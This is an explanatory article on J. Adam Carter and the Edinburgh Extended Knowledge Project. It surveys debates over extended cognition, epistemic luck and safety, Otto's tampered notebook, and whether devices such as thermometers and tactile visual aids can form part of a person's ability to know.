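# J. Adam Carter and the Edinburgh Extended Knowledge Project: can a person and a device know something together?

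## The extended mind thesis and the Edinburgh project on knowledge

The Extended Knowledge Project was a philosophical research programme at the University of Edinburgh from 2013 to 2015. Its researchers asked whether someone who gets a truth by using a device, such as a notebook, a telescope or a phone, knows that truth. They also asked whether the device is then part of what makes it knowledge or only something the person used to get it. Answering these questions meant joining epistemology, the theory of knowledge, to the philosophy of mind, where philosophers had been disputing the boundaries of thinking since 1998. J. Adam Carter joined the project as one of its two postdoctoral fellows. He is now professor of philosophy at Glasgow, and the publications on the University of Glasgow's *Professor J Adam Carter* page include work on extended cognition, human enhancement, trust and AI.

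Most people would agree that an astronomer can know things by using a telescope. Whether the telescope shares in that knowing is a separate question. The Edinburgh philosophers thought it might, based on an argument about minds.

### Otto and Inga

In *The extended mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. (They note that their names are listed in order of degree of belief in the central thesis, with Clark first.) They started from the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in imagination, but only about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. They had also found that players often press the button to find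 out whether a shape fits, not just to position it.

Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking. But the button and the screen do the same computational job, and the only obvious difference is that they are outside the skull. Treating them differently for that reason would assume the point in dispute. Clark and Chalmers therefore proposed the parity principle, which holds that if a part of the world functions as a process that we would readily count as cognitive "were it done in the head", then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

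One natural objection is that a brain goes everywhere with its owner, while a calculator can be left on a desk. Clark and Chalmers saw some merit in this, but took it to show mainly that the link between person and tool must be reliable. Even a brain isn't always fully available, since people sleep and get drunk.

Clark and Chalmers admitted that someone could accept this account of processes and still hold that beliefs depend on the brain alone. They used the story of Otto and Inga to argue that beliefs, too, can extend beyond the brain. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was there even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking up what he needs. He hears of the same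 exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto, too, had his belief before he looked, and that the notebook entry was part of it.

Clark and Chalmers based their case for this on how we explain action. We explain Inga's walk by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about the address, and they thought we should explain Otto's the same way. The alternative is to cite his wish, his belief that the address is in the notebook, and the further fact of what he wrote there. We would then need the same extra term for nearly everything Otto does, and they thought it as unnecessary as explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. They added a twin who is physically identical to Otto inside the skin but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. If beliefs guide action, the two men differ in belief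 although nothing inside them differs.

An opponent can point out that a thief could take Otto's notebook, that Inga retrieves her information faster, or that Otto has to read his with his eyes. Clark and Chalmers called all of these differences shallow. They replied that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that a person with a slow memory still has beliefs. They also argued that if Otto and his notebook form one system, information passing between them is more like recollection than perception. This last reply is weaker than the others because it assumes the conclusion. Clark and Chalmers partly conceded this when they said the objection about perception begs the question against them and answered it from the standpoint of the view they were defending.

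Clark and Chalmers did not want everything written down to count as a belief, so they listed the features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. He rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it, he can get the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds. They listed a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they doubted that belief requires it, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark's later list keeps availability, easy access and automatic trust but drops past endorsement. Philosophers call these the "trust and glue" conditions. They are meant to address the worry about cognitive bloat, which is that under looser conditions everything a person can look up would become part of what that person thinks or knows.

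The doubtful last condition is important because, if belief requires past endorsement, Otto does not believe an entry that a stranger forges in his notebook. Without that requirement, he may believe it. Clark and Chalmers raised this case but declined to settle it.

### Extended, distributed and embedded cognition

*Varieties of Externalism*, the Edinburgh group's 2014 survey by Carter, Kallestrup and colleagues, separates several claims that have similar names. An argument for one of them often doesn't support the others. Extended cognition is a claim about processes, for example that the pencil marks are part of the calculating when a person does long multiplication on paper. The extended mind thesis is a claim about states, such as Otto's belief about the museum, and most philosophers find it harder to accept. Distributed cognition is a claim about processes spread across several people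 and their instruments, as in a research team.

Philosophers argue for the extended mind thesis and for extended cognition in different ways. The case for Otto depends on the parity principle and on our everyday idea of what memory does. Supporters of extended and distributed cognition can instead use dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. On this approach, two things form a single system when they continually affect each other, so that neither one's behaviour makes sense without the other's. For example, what I write on the page changes what I think next, which changes what I write. This argument doesn't require that Otto have a belief stored on paper, so a philosopher can reject the extended mind thesis and keep extended cognition. According to Wheeler, some later theorists have played down the parity principle. They care less about whether the outer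 part resembles an inner one than about how well the two work together.

All of these views go beyond embedded cognition, the more modest view that thinking may depend heavily on its surroundings but happens entirely within the organism. On the embedded view, Otto's notebook is extremely useful, and he forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Robert Rupert's critical article *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) defines its target as the stronger view that cognitive processing "literally extends" into the environment. Michael Wheeler thinks the stronger view is defensible but accepts that its supporters bear the burden of proof.

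In their annotated bibliography *Epistemology and Active Externalism*, Carter and Palermos report no consensus on how to distinguish extended from embedded cognition, and they suspect that some much-discussed "mundane" examples of extended cognition are really embedded. The distinction matters a good deal for the theory of knowledge. If the notebook only helps Otto think, any credit for getting things right goes to his own faculties, including his skill in using notebooks. If the notebook is part of his thinking, the ability that earns the credit may include the notebook itself.

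### Knowledge through ability

That talk of credit comes from virtue reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief produced by the knower's own reliable ability. "Virtue" here means a faculty that works well, such as good eyesight, not moral goodness. Ernest Sosa gives the example of an expert archer whose arrow is blown off course by a gust, then steered back to the target by a guardian angel. The shot was skilful and it hit, but it did not hit because of the skill. Similarly, a person may reason well and end up with a true belief through luck unrelated to the reasoning. On this view, the person does not know, since knowledge requires that the belief be true because of the ability.

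Virtue reliabilists commonly hold that an ability belongs to a person if it is part of their cognitive character, a connected set of stable and reliable ways of forming beliefs. This includes eyesight and trained skills such as reading X-rays, but not lucky hunches.

This definition does not require a knower's abilities to lie inside the body, though epistemologists had mostly assumed, out of habit, that they do. Duncan Pritchard, who would later lead the project, told the blog Imperfect Cognitions that his interest began when he joined Edinburgh in 2007 and had cognitive scientists and Andy Clark as colleagues, while his own discipline remained "strikingly individualistic in outlook". In a 2010 paper on cognitive ability and extended cognition, he argued that every theory of knowledge must accommodate the idea that knowing involves ability, and that the ability required could include parts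 of the world outside the body. Carter and Palermos list it as the first paper to connect extended cognition with virtue epistemology, and Pritchard believes it was the first of any kind on the epistemology of extended cognition.

Palermos (2011), in *Belief-forming processes, extended*, argued that virtue reliabilism and extended cognition are compatible and support each other. People plainly gain knowledge with telescopes and microscopes. Virtue reliabilism ties knowledge to the workings of a person's cognitive system, and a telescope does not seem to be part of one. So the theory seems to imply that people lack this knowledge, unless a telescope in proper use becomes part of the user's cognitive system.

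In the same year, Krist Vaesen drew a different conclusion from this tension, using extended cognition to argue against virtue reliabilism. Christoph Kelp later defended the theory against him. Ben Kotzee has since offered a solution that does not require extended cognition. On his account, users earn credit for having learned to use the technology correctly, and this skill can lie within the user. Palermos's argument therefore has force mainly for people who already accept virtue reliabilism and doubt that the user's skill is enough to explain the success. Even if a theory of knowledge allows for extended abilities, that is not evidence that anyone has them.

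### The project and its publications

By the time Carter arrived, the central idea was already in print, and Clark, Pritchard and Vaesen had edited a journal issue on extended cognition and epistemology in 2012. The project turned this work into an organised programme. The University of Edinburgh records a grant of £505,482 from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, with formal dates from 1 January 2013 to 15 February 2016. The group's own account, the Extended Knowledge Project's *The Project*, gives 2013 to 2015. Pritchard was principal investigator, with Clark and Jesper Kallestrup as co-investigators. Carter, who came mainly from epistemology, and S. Orestis Palermos, who came mainly from cognitive science, held the postdoctoral posts. Around fifty researchers elsewhere formed a wider network.

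The Extended Knowledge Project planned to work in three phases, first mapping the possible positions, then studying what extended cognition means for individual knowledge, and finally studying knowledge spread over groups. Questions for the second phase included whether a person who knows something through a device is less responsible for the belief, and whether such knowledge has the special value that philosophers usually claim for knowledge. The project also had offshoots in informatics and in education, where Carter led a pilot programme.

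*Varieties of Externalism* surveys the field, and much of it separates two meanings of "externalist". In epistemology, an externalist holds that a belief can be justified by something the believer could not discover by reflection. In the philosophy of mind, an externalist holds that thinking, or what a thought is about, depends on more than what is in the head. It is not obvious that accepting either view commits anyone to the other, and Carter and Palermos argued in a separate paper that it does not. They think people sense a conflict between extended minds and the demand for reflective access because they assume that the knower ends at the skin. Declan Smithies drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that justification requires reflective access, that an extended mind is incompatible with this requirement, and that the extended mind thesis is therefore false. The disagreement seems to depend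 largely on whether Otto's opening his notebook can count as reflection, which is close to the question of whether the notebook is part of his mind.

All the members of the team except Clark edited the 2014 issue of *Philosophical Issues* on extended knowledge, in which the survey appeared. The contributors held different views. Mikkel Gerken preferred a form of embedded cognition. Kelp thought that any plausible theory of knowledge should at least be compatible with extended cognition. Åsa Wikforss argued that extended knowledge presupposes neither externalism in epistemology nor virtue epistemology, which would make the Edinburgh group's favourite theory one option among several.

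The whole team then edited two volumes, which Oxford University Press published in 2018. *Extended Epistemology* covers individuals and their devices. Its reviewer in NDPR (2018), a journal of philosophy book reviews, remarked that even if minds extend, "extended knowledge doesn't come easy". In one chapter, Kenneth Aizawa imagines two students who both score 92 in an exam, Opie by studying and Otis by secretly reading the answers off cards. Otis, who has done no work, argues that the cards satisfy the trust and glue conditions. The professor fails him, and Aizawa thinks the professor is right. The reviewer suspected that education has its own rules for giving credit. Cards written for a single exam may also not be constant enough in Otis's life to qualify, since Clark and Chalmers were reluctant to attribute a standing belief to someone who consults a guidebook once. In a more everyday case,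 Isaac Record and Boaz Miller argue that drivers who navigate by phone have a responsibility to check its directions, so automatic trust, one of the conditions for extension, is missing from what looks like a model case.

*Socially Extended Epistemology* belongs to the project's strand on groups, where Palermos did much of the work. He argued that when members of a group interact closely enough, cognitive science has to treat the group itself as a system. With Deborah Tollefsen, he applied the idea to skills such as a sports team's play or a jazz band's improvisation, which do not always reduce to what each member can do. Wray (2018), in *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?*, objected that Pritchard's account of knowledge fits knowledge extended through artifacts better than knowledge extended through colleagues. According to NDPR's review of *Socially Extended Epistemology*, that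 account requires that a true belief be due to the knower's abilities and that the knower take responsibility for it, and Wray finds that scientists in large collaborations do not meet both conditions. In a paper on group knowledge and defeat, listed among the project's outputs, Carter argues that a widely accepted account of group knowledge cannot explain how a group loses its knowledge when it encounters good evidence against its beliefs.

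Carter's distinctive step on individual knowledge was to ask what happens when the parity principle is extended from thinking to knowing. He and Kallestrup proposed an epistemic parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head yields knowledge if we would say it did were it inside the head. They applied it to cases of memory like Otto's.

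## Otto's tampered notebook: does equal treatment of minds carry over to knowledge?

Carter stated the epistemic parity principle alone in *Extended Cognition and Epistemic Luck* (2013), before he and Kallestrup took it up together. He wanted it to fill a gap in Clark and Chalmers's argument. Their parity principle concerns only what counts as part of thinking. Someone could consistently agree that the notebook is part of Otto's remembering and still hold that Inga knows where the museum is and Otto doesn't, because remembering on paper isn't good enough for knowledge. Clark had complained of "bioprejudice", a bias against processes merely because they happen outside the body or involve no living tissue. Carter thinks this person still has that bias, but applies it to knowledge instead of the mind.

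The epistemic parity principle rules this out, and Carter uses it to test theories of knowledge. A theory conflicts with extended cognition if it implies that a person would stop knowing something when a thought process in their head is replaced by its external counterpart and everything else relevant to knowledge stays the same.

In *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory*, Carter and Kallestrup support the demand for equal treatment by imagining changes to Inga. Suppose she carried her biological memory around in a portable vat, or a surgeon replaced part of it with a silicon chip that did the same job. We would still count the memory in the vat, or the chip, as part of her remembering, so neither place nor material seems to matter. It is harder to say when two cases are the same in everything else that bears on knowledge.

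### Safety and the barn façades

Carter tested the principle on cases of luck. Philosophers widely agree that someone who is right by luck does not know, but some kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. The Swedes were lucky to win the battle of Narva in 1700, when the Russians outnumbered them ten to one and a snowstorm helped the Swedes, but we can still know that they won. A detective may find a written confession by chance and still learn from it that someone was planning a murder. On Pritchard's account, luck rules out knowledge when the person could easily have been wrong, given how they formed the belief.

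Philosophers make this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A world is nearby if it differs little from the actual one. A true belief is lucky in the harmful sense if it is false in nearly all the nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. Philosophers call a belief safe if it is free of this luck.

The standard example is a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. In Carter's version, Jimmy is driving through the countryside and wants to teach his son the word "barn". He points to what happens to be the only real barn in the area. The rest are façades that he could not tell from a real barn, and he could just as easily have pointed to one of them. Most epistemologists say that Jimmy does not know he is looking at a barn.

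Jimmy's eyes work well and he uses them properly. The problem is his surroundings, so philosophers call this environmental luck. Shep, by contrast, mistakes a sheep-shaped rock for a sheep, and he is right that there is a sheep in the field only because a real one is hidden behind the rock. As Carter and colleagues point out, the barn case is awkward for virtue reliabilism because Jimmy has a good ability and exercises it. A safety condition explains what he lacks.

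### One correct entry

Carter then gave Otto a similar problem. Otto looks in his notebook for the time of today's doctor's appointment and finds noon, which is correct. He doesn't know that a jokester stole the notebook and changed the entries for his other appointments that day to an hour earlier, but overlooked this one. Otto has found the one true entry among false ones, much as Jimmy found the one real barn, so he seems not to know when his appointment is.

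That verdict raises no problem until we ask why his belief is unsafe. To test for safety, we have to hold fixed the way he formed the belief, including at least the cognitive process he used. Otherwise, as Carter explains in a later handbook chapter, *Epistemic Luck and the Extended Mind*, it might make no difference to safety whether someone was drunk when drawing an inference.

By the parity principle, Otto's notebook is part of his belief-forming process, so we have to hold the notebook fixed too. Its entries are the contents of his memory, so they stay the same, including the correct entry for noon. In nearly every nearby world where Otto consults a notebook with the right time in it, he gets the time right, so his belief is safe. We can make it unsafe again by letting the entry vary from world to world, but that treats the notebook as part of his surroundings, which violates the parity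 principle.

Whether Otto's belief is safe can depend on how we describe his process, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 20 nearby ways the theft could have gone. In 18 of them the jokester also changes the doctor's appointment to eleven, and in two he overlooks it. If Otto's process is "reading whatever the notebook has in it", all 20 count, and his belief is unsafe because he is wrong in 18. If his process is "reading a notebook that has noon in it", only two count, and his belief is safe because he is right in both, even though the jokester's behaviour is the same under either description.

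Hirvelä (2018), in *How to Stay Safe While Extending the Mind*, replied that Carter used too simple a version of safety, because it ignored other beliefs that the person could easily have formed by the same method. Otto could easily have looked up a different appointment and got it wrong, so his belief is unsafe even if we hold every entry fixed. The barn case gives some independent support for including these other beliefs. Suppose the real barn is red and none of the façades are. Jimmy's belief "that's a red barn" could not easily have been false, yet he still seems not to know.

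This is a good reply, but it requires a decision about which other beliefs count. If too many count, hardly any belief is safe, and if too few do, too many beliefs qualify as safe. Hirvelä prefers to count possible answers to the question the person is asking, and thinks the choice makes no difference to Otto's case, but it seems to make a large one. If Otto is asking when he is seeing the doctor, the notebook gives him only the right answer, and his belief is safe again. His belief is unsafe only if he is asking a wider question, such as what he has planned today.

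### The man who forgets his other appointments

Carter's other conflict concerns the epistemic parity principle, and it arises even if we can explain why Otto's belief is unsafe. Under this principle, if Otto doesn't know, then someone in the same position with an ordinary memory shouldn't know either. Carter describes a man without Alzheimer's who, unusually for him, misremembers his other appointments as earlier than they are, but clearly remembers that he is seeing the doctor at noon.

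This man does seem to know. He could have forgotten the doctor's appointment, but he didn't, and a near miss like this doesn't usually matter. Carter compares him with Phineas, a railway worker whose accident with an iron rod leaves him a bit angrier. The accident could easily have damaged his memory of an appointment, but it didn't, so he still knows when the appointment is. So the forgetful man knows and Otto doesn't, and the only difference between them is supposed to be that Otto's memory is on paper rather than in his head.

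The argument is weakest in assuming that the two cases match. Nobody has interfered with the forgetful man as someone has with Otto's notebook, so Carter treats the man's own neurology as the counterpart of the jokester. Hirvelä denies that the cases match, arguing that Otto's memory is no longer a good faculty while the forgetful man's still is. Hirvelä adds that many philosophers think remembering something is a way of knowing it, which would explain why a man who "remembers" his appointment seems to know about it.

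### Ways out

Both conflicts disappear if Otto knows after all. Since his case is so like Jimmy's, Carter thinks that anyone who says this should say that Jimmy knows too. Sosa allows Jimmy animal knowledge, which is true belief that comes from competence, but not reflective knowledge, which also requires the person to recognise or take for granted that the belief is competent. One could say the same of Otto. Carter objects that most epistemologists don't accept two grades of knowledge, so this would reconcile extended cognition only with a minority view. But that doesn't show that the solution is wrong.

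There is also evidence that the verdict on Jimmy is less secure than philosophers assume. In 2012, David Colaço, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich surveyed people about barn façade cases. People treated these cases differently from ordinary ones, but less so than the consensus among philosophers would suggest, and older people were less willing than younger people to say that the driver knew. Carter sets this aside because it isn't clear what such surveys mean for epistemology, and he doesn't want a solution that depends on settling that. This is a reasonable way to limit the paper, but both conflicts start from the verdict that Otto doesn't know, and that verdict rests mainly on his likeness to Jimmy.

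Carter also considers keeping the verdict and adding the jokester to Otto's process, so that there is tampering in every world we look at. This doesn't work, because the jokester we would be holding fixed is the actual one, who overlooked the doctor's appointment, so Otto would still get the time right. It is also hard to see how the jokester could be part of Otto's memory. Otto and his notebook affect each other in a way that Otto and the jokester don't, and a principle loose enough to include the jokester would lead to cognitive bloat.

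The remaining option is to find Otto a different counterpart. Suppose a man remembers seeing "noon" on a note on the kitchen table and concludes that he is seeing the doctor at noon. The note was about lunch the next day, but by coincidence he is right. He clearly doesn't know, so if he is Otto's counterpart, the two cases get the same verdict. Carter answers that this man is like Shep, who mistook a rock for a sheep. Otto makes no such mistake, because he reads the right entry and it is true.

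Carter thought it premature to call either extended cognition or the view that environmental luck rules out knowledge "just plain wrong", and suggested that supporters of both re-examine some of their commitments. Those who explain knowledge by the absence of luck need to say more exactly what we should hold fixed. Pritchard had admitted that his own account was vague on this point. Supporters of extended cognition need a way to extend thinking into the world while still distinguishing a thinker's activity from the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers had come to see a related difficulty behind the objection that Otto reads his notebook with his eyes, since perception and action look like natural borders between the mind and the world.

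In the handbook chapter, Carter adds that it is no longer clear what kind of luck Otto has. If the notebook is part of his mind, its false entries are not part of his environment, so "environmental luck" seems the wrong name. But Otto's case also differs from Shep's, because nothing has gone wrong between Otto's reason for his belief and the fact that makes it true.

### Jarvis's tampered brain

Benjamin Jarvis replied to Carter in 2015 with a case in which the jokester tampers with a man's memory instead of a notebook. The man, who has a normal memory, correctly remembers that he is seeing the doctor at noon. Without his knowledge, the jokester has used drugs and subliminal suggestion to plant false memories of his other appointments that day, but has overlooked this one. Jarvis uses the case to question whether it matters that Otto's mind is extended.

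This man is a closer match for Otto than Carter's forgetful man is, because both are victims of tampering, and it is much less obvious that he knows. If he doesn't, his case agrees with Otto's and the epistemic parity principle survives. If he does, it becomes easier to believe that Otto does too. Jarvis's case therefore greatly weakens the conflict over epistemic parity. It doesn't settle what to hold fixed when we test for safety, but it suggests that the problem isn't specific to notebooks. Even when a person's memories are all stored in the brain, we have to decide whether they stay the same across nearby worlds.

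Jarvis went further and argued that extended cognition has no systematic consequences for the theory of knowledge. He thought the theory of knowledge could instead help us decide what is part of a mind. If an outside object can't do for knowledge what memory does, we have a reason to deny that the object is memory.

### Why should Otto trust his notebook?

Even if nobody tampers with his notebook, Otto may need some reason to rely on it. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, argue that he can't get one. They begin with cognitive bloat, the worry that too much will count as part of the mind. Telo keeps a phone book in his desk and looks up numbers when he needs them, but it is hard to believe that the whole book is part of his memory. Clark's trust and glue conditions may not be strict enough to exclude it. The conditions would also admit a reliable thermometer in the head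 of a man who doesn't know it is there and automatically believes its readings, although most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature.

Carter and Kallestrup therefore add that the person must endorse the resource as reliable, and that this endorsement must itself come from a reliable source. If the man with the thermometer came to trust it because of a fortune cookie, he would be no better off. Otto can't meet this requirement. His biological memory is failing, so he can't rely on that. His notebook is reliable, but using it to establish its own reliability is circular, like trusting a book about Rome because it contains the sentence "Everything in this book is reliable."

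Otto might try to build a track record by writing down truths, reading them later and counting how often the notebook has preserved them. But to know that an entry hasn't changed, he has to know what he originally wrote, which requires either his memory or the notebook. A trustworthy friend could tell him that the notebook is reliable, but he would soon forget this unless he wrote it down. If he wrote it in the notebook, he would be relying on the notebook to establish its own reliability. Carter and Kallestrup mention that he could write it somewhere else, but they say little about why that wouldn't help. They add that the endorsement must also make sense from Otto's own point of view, which would require him to connect and revise many of his beliefs, again using his memory.

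Some philosophers think that circular support is harmless unless the person already doubts the conclusion. Carter and Kallestrup reply that circular support wouldn't help Otto even if he had no opinion about whether the notebook is reliable, because he needs to accept that it is before its entries can give him evidence of anything.

They say they have not shown extended cognition to be false. The trap is also hardest to escape for people who, like Otto, use a device to make up for a failing ability. Someone with a good memory must meet the same conditions but has more abilities to draw on. According to Jose (2024), in *Extended Mind Hypothesis and Extended Knowledge*, Aizawa objected that a phone directory can pass the endorsement test, since its user can endorse it as reliable. Telo, whose memory is fine, could do so without circularity. The added condition would then let in his phone book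 and keep out Otto's notebook, the reverse of what it was meant to do.

The condition also raises a question of fairness, because neither Inga nor young children have had to endorse their own memories. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that the condition might apply only to devices, or that we might drop it when a device replaces a faculty that people normally have from birth. If it applies only to devices, Otto has to do more than Inga to know the same thing, which seems to conflict with epistemic parity. If we drop it for replacements, Otto's notebook seems to qualify for the exemption.

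The NDPR reviewer of *Extended Epistemology* replied more simply that circularity is a problem for most theories of knowledge, so extended knowledge may be no worse off. Inga can't show that her memory is reliable without at some point relying on it, because she has to remember her past successes to count them. Carter and Kallestrup note a difference: Inga could use her own memory to check Otto's notebook, so an independent check is at least possible. But Inga's friends could check her memory too, and nobody thinks she has to ask them before she knows where the museum is.

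## Thermometers and sensory aids: when a device becomes part of a person's ability to know

Otto's notebook gives back what he once wrote in it, whereas a thermometer or a telescope gives its user new information. This raises the question of whether a device can help to produce knowledge as well as preserve it. Pritchard discussed such devices in his 2010 paper, where he asked what it takes for a reliable way of forming beliefs to become part of a person's cognitive character. Philosophers call this process cognitive integration.

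### Temp, Alvin and Jenny

Temp's job is to record a room's temperature by reading a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a range. But whenever Temp looks at it, someone hiding near the thermostat adjusts the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp is always right, but Pritchard thinks he doesn't know the temperature, and Palermos and Clark agree.

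Temp's beliefs even seem to pass the safety test that caused so much trouble for Otto, because Temp could not easily be wrong while the helper stays at work. But the helper adjusts the room to match the thermometer, when the thermometer should be responding to the room. Carter and colleagues conclude that people earn no credit for a true belief if someone else changes the world to match it. Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, compares Temp to a darts player whose intelligent dart can find any target on the board. We would stop admiring her aim once we heard about the dart. He adds that this matters in practice because Temp's method will fail if the helper falls ill.

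Pritchard's next case, which he credits to Alvin Plantinga, involves a reliable process inside the head. Alvin has recently developed a brain lesion that causes him, at random but reliably, to form true beliefs about complicated sums. He doesn't know the answers, so reliability is not enough for knowledge even when its source is internal. We therefore can't blame Temp's lack of knowledge on his thermometer and helper being outside his head. Palermos attributes Alvin's failure to the newness of the lesion, since Alvin has no habit of relying on it and has had no chance to find it trustworthy.

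Pritchard considered two ways to state what is missing. Under the strong condition, a person knows something if and only if her true belief comes from a reliable process that belongs to her cognitive character, so that her success is "primarily" creditable to her cognitive agency. Under the weak condition, her success need only be creditable to her agency "to a significant degree". The weak condition is also only necessary for knowledge, so someone could meet it and still not know.

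Pritchard chose the weak condition because the strong one rules out too much ordinary knowledge. Suppose Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. The stranger knows the area and tells her the way. Most of the credit for her true belief belongs to the stranger, so on the strong condition she doesn't know the way, and neither do most people who learn things by asking. But Jenny deserves some credit, because she wouldn't have asked an obvious tourist or believed an obviously false answer. The weak condition also copes better with Jimmy, who pointed to the only real barn among façades. His true belief is mostly due to his eyesight, so the strong condition implies that he knows. The weak condition lets Pritchard add a separate requirement of safety, which Jimmy's belief doesn't meet.

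Jenny's case also helps critics of extended knowledge. She knows the way mainly thanks to a stranger, who isn't part of her mind. Presumably she could also know something mainly thanks to a thermometer without the thermometer being part of her mind. The weak condition allows for extended abilities, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone has them.

### Tempo's thermometer

Pritchard's first answer is that Temp's method would become an ability of his own if he found out about the helper. He would then know that his method works and why, and could take responsibility for relying on it. The same goes for Alvin if he learns about his lesion. But this would be far too much to ask of everyone, since a child can see that there is a dog in the room without knowing anything about how eyes work.

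Pritchard therefore imagined Tempo, who has had a reliable temperature sensor attached to him since birth and lives in a society where everyone finds this natural. Tempo doesn't have to know that the sensor is reliable, or why. It is enough that its readings fit with his other beliefs and that he would respond if they clashed, for example if he felt cold next to a fire.

Pritchard thought that a person who acquires such a device later in life should first form a view about whether it is reliable and why. Suppose a man wakes from a coma with the sensor in place and doesn't know it is there. Pritchard's intuition is that the man doesn't know the temperature at first, but this intuition weakens as time passes. After three years, the man has a long record of temperature beliefs that have agreed with his other senses, and he would have noticed if they hadn't.

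Clark doubts that people need even this trial period. A well-designed device might provide knowledge as soon as it is in place, just as some newborn animals must rely on their senses before they can safely test them. In an example he borrows from Fred Adams, people with replacement lenses after cataract surgery trust what they see, perhaps immediately, and don't need to understand the lenses.

These views bear on the case of TrueTemp, Keith Lehrer's name for the man in the previous section with a thermometer in his head. Most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. But the usual description leaves out how long he has had the thermometer and whether its readings ever clash with what he feels. If Pritchard is right about the man from the coma, TrueTemp may come to know the temperature without ever discovering the device.

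### Blind users and two-way interaction

Palermos wanted a test for integration that didn't depend on first deciding who deserves credit. His main example is Travis, a blind man who has used a tactile aid for five years. A small camera on his sunglasses records the scene, and the device turns the image into a pattern of stimulation on his tongue. Travis moves his head, perceives a chair, walks up to it confidently and sits down. Some users of these aids have said using them feels like seeing.

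Travis and his aid continuously affect each other. When he turns his head, the image changes, which changes the pattern on his tongue, which affects where he turns next. Palermos holds that a device becomes part of a person's thinking only if it meets Clark's trust and glue conditions and also interacts with the person in this way. Clark had treated such interaction as sufficient but not necessary.

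Palermos draws support from dynamical systems theory. Let x be the state of the person and y the state of the device. If the device only feeds information to the person, the equation for how x changes includes y, but the equation for how y changes doesn't include x. We can therefore work out the device's behavior first, and then its effect on the person. When the influence runs both ways, each equation includes the other's state, and we have to solve them together. In *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, Palermos (2015) gives two reasons for treating the person and device as one system in this case. The pair has properties that neither has alone, and we can't divide its activity neatly into outputs from one part and inputs to the other.

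This test separates cases that Pritchard's test treats alike. If Temp learns about the helper, he can know the temperature, but his thermometer still only delivers readings to him. Palermos compares this to the way Jenny learns from testimony. Tempo's sensor goes where he goes, so he learns how its readings change as he approaches a fire or moves away from it, and Palermos counts the sensor as part of his ability to know. Palermos says the same of a telescope when an astronomer moves it and adjusts its lenses until a blur comes into focus as a planet.

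A critic might accept all this and still give the credit to Travis's training. Palermos replies that we can't separate the training from the use of the device, and that even if we could, the device is what makes Travis sensitive to the facts. He compares a novice who has a working aid with an expert who has a faulty one. The novice can't form any beliefs at first but will succeed with enough experience, while the expert will only ever be right by luck. Palermos concludes that the device is the most important part of the explanation, so virtue reliabilists must count it as part of the person's cognitive system.

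The comparison is unfair because the novice gets time to learn while nobody repairs the expert's device. On the first day, neither of them can find a chair. There is also evidence that the user contributes a great deal. In 2001, Sampaio, Maris and Bach-y-Rita used a standard eye test to measure blind people's acuity through electrodes on the tongue. The test asks people to judge which way a letter E is pointing. Without training, average acuity was 20/860, meaning that people had to be 20 feet away to make out what someone with normal sight can make out at 860. Nine hours of training doubled their acuity, which is hard to explain if the device deserves most of the credit. Even if the device is important, that doesn't make it part of anyone's mind, just as daylight isn't part of a birdwatcher's eyesight even though she can't see birds without it.

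### Causes and parts

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make this last point in general terms. In a passage Palermos quotes, they say that if a thing is causally connected to a cognitive process, "it simply does not follow" that the thing is part of that process. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. We could instead take the embedded view, on which Travis's thinking depends heavily on his aid but takes place inside him.

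Palermos agrees that a one-way cause of a process doesn't thereby become part of it. He thinks two-way interaction is different, because the embedded view treats a tool as feeding into a separate process, and in Travis's case there is none. He adds that Robert Rupert, a critic of extended cognition, concedes that dynamical systems theory can strongly support it. When a referee objected that defenders of the embedded view could accept two-way interaction and still deny that cognition is extended, Palermos replied that their view would then be no different from his.

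This seems too quick. The equations may show that we have to study Travis and his aid together, but they don't show that the combined system is a thinker, or that all of it belongs to Travis. Two people dancing also adjust to each other continuously, and we may need to model them as a pair, but neither becomes part of the other's sense of balance. To decide which coupled systems are cognitive, we need an account of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that cognitive processes work with representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't derive from anyone's conventions. Palermos finds this unclear. Following Susan Hurley, he would rather draw the boundary according to whichever scientific explanations turn out to work best. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim that Travis's mind includes his aid a prediction about science, which the interaction argument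 hasn't established.

### Who gets the credit?

Krist Vaesen used extended cognition to argue against virtue reliabilism. His example is an airport baggage inspector called Sissi. The job is so dull that inspectors stop paying attention, so the airport installs scanners that occasionally show a false image of a suspicious object. This keeps Sissi alert, and one day she spots a real gun that she would most likely have missed with the old scanner. Vaesen thinks she knows that the gun is there. But her own abilities are the same as before, so he credits the new technology or whoever decided to install it. If he is right, people can have knowledge without deserving credit for it.

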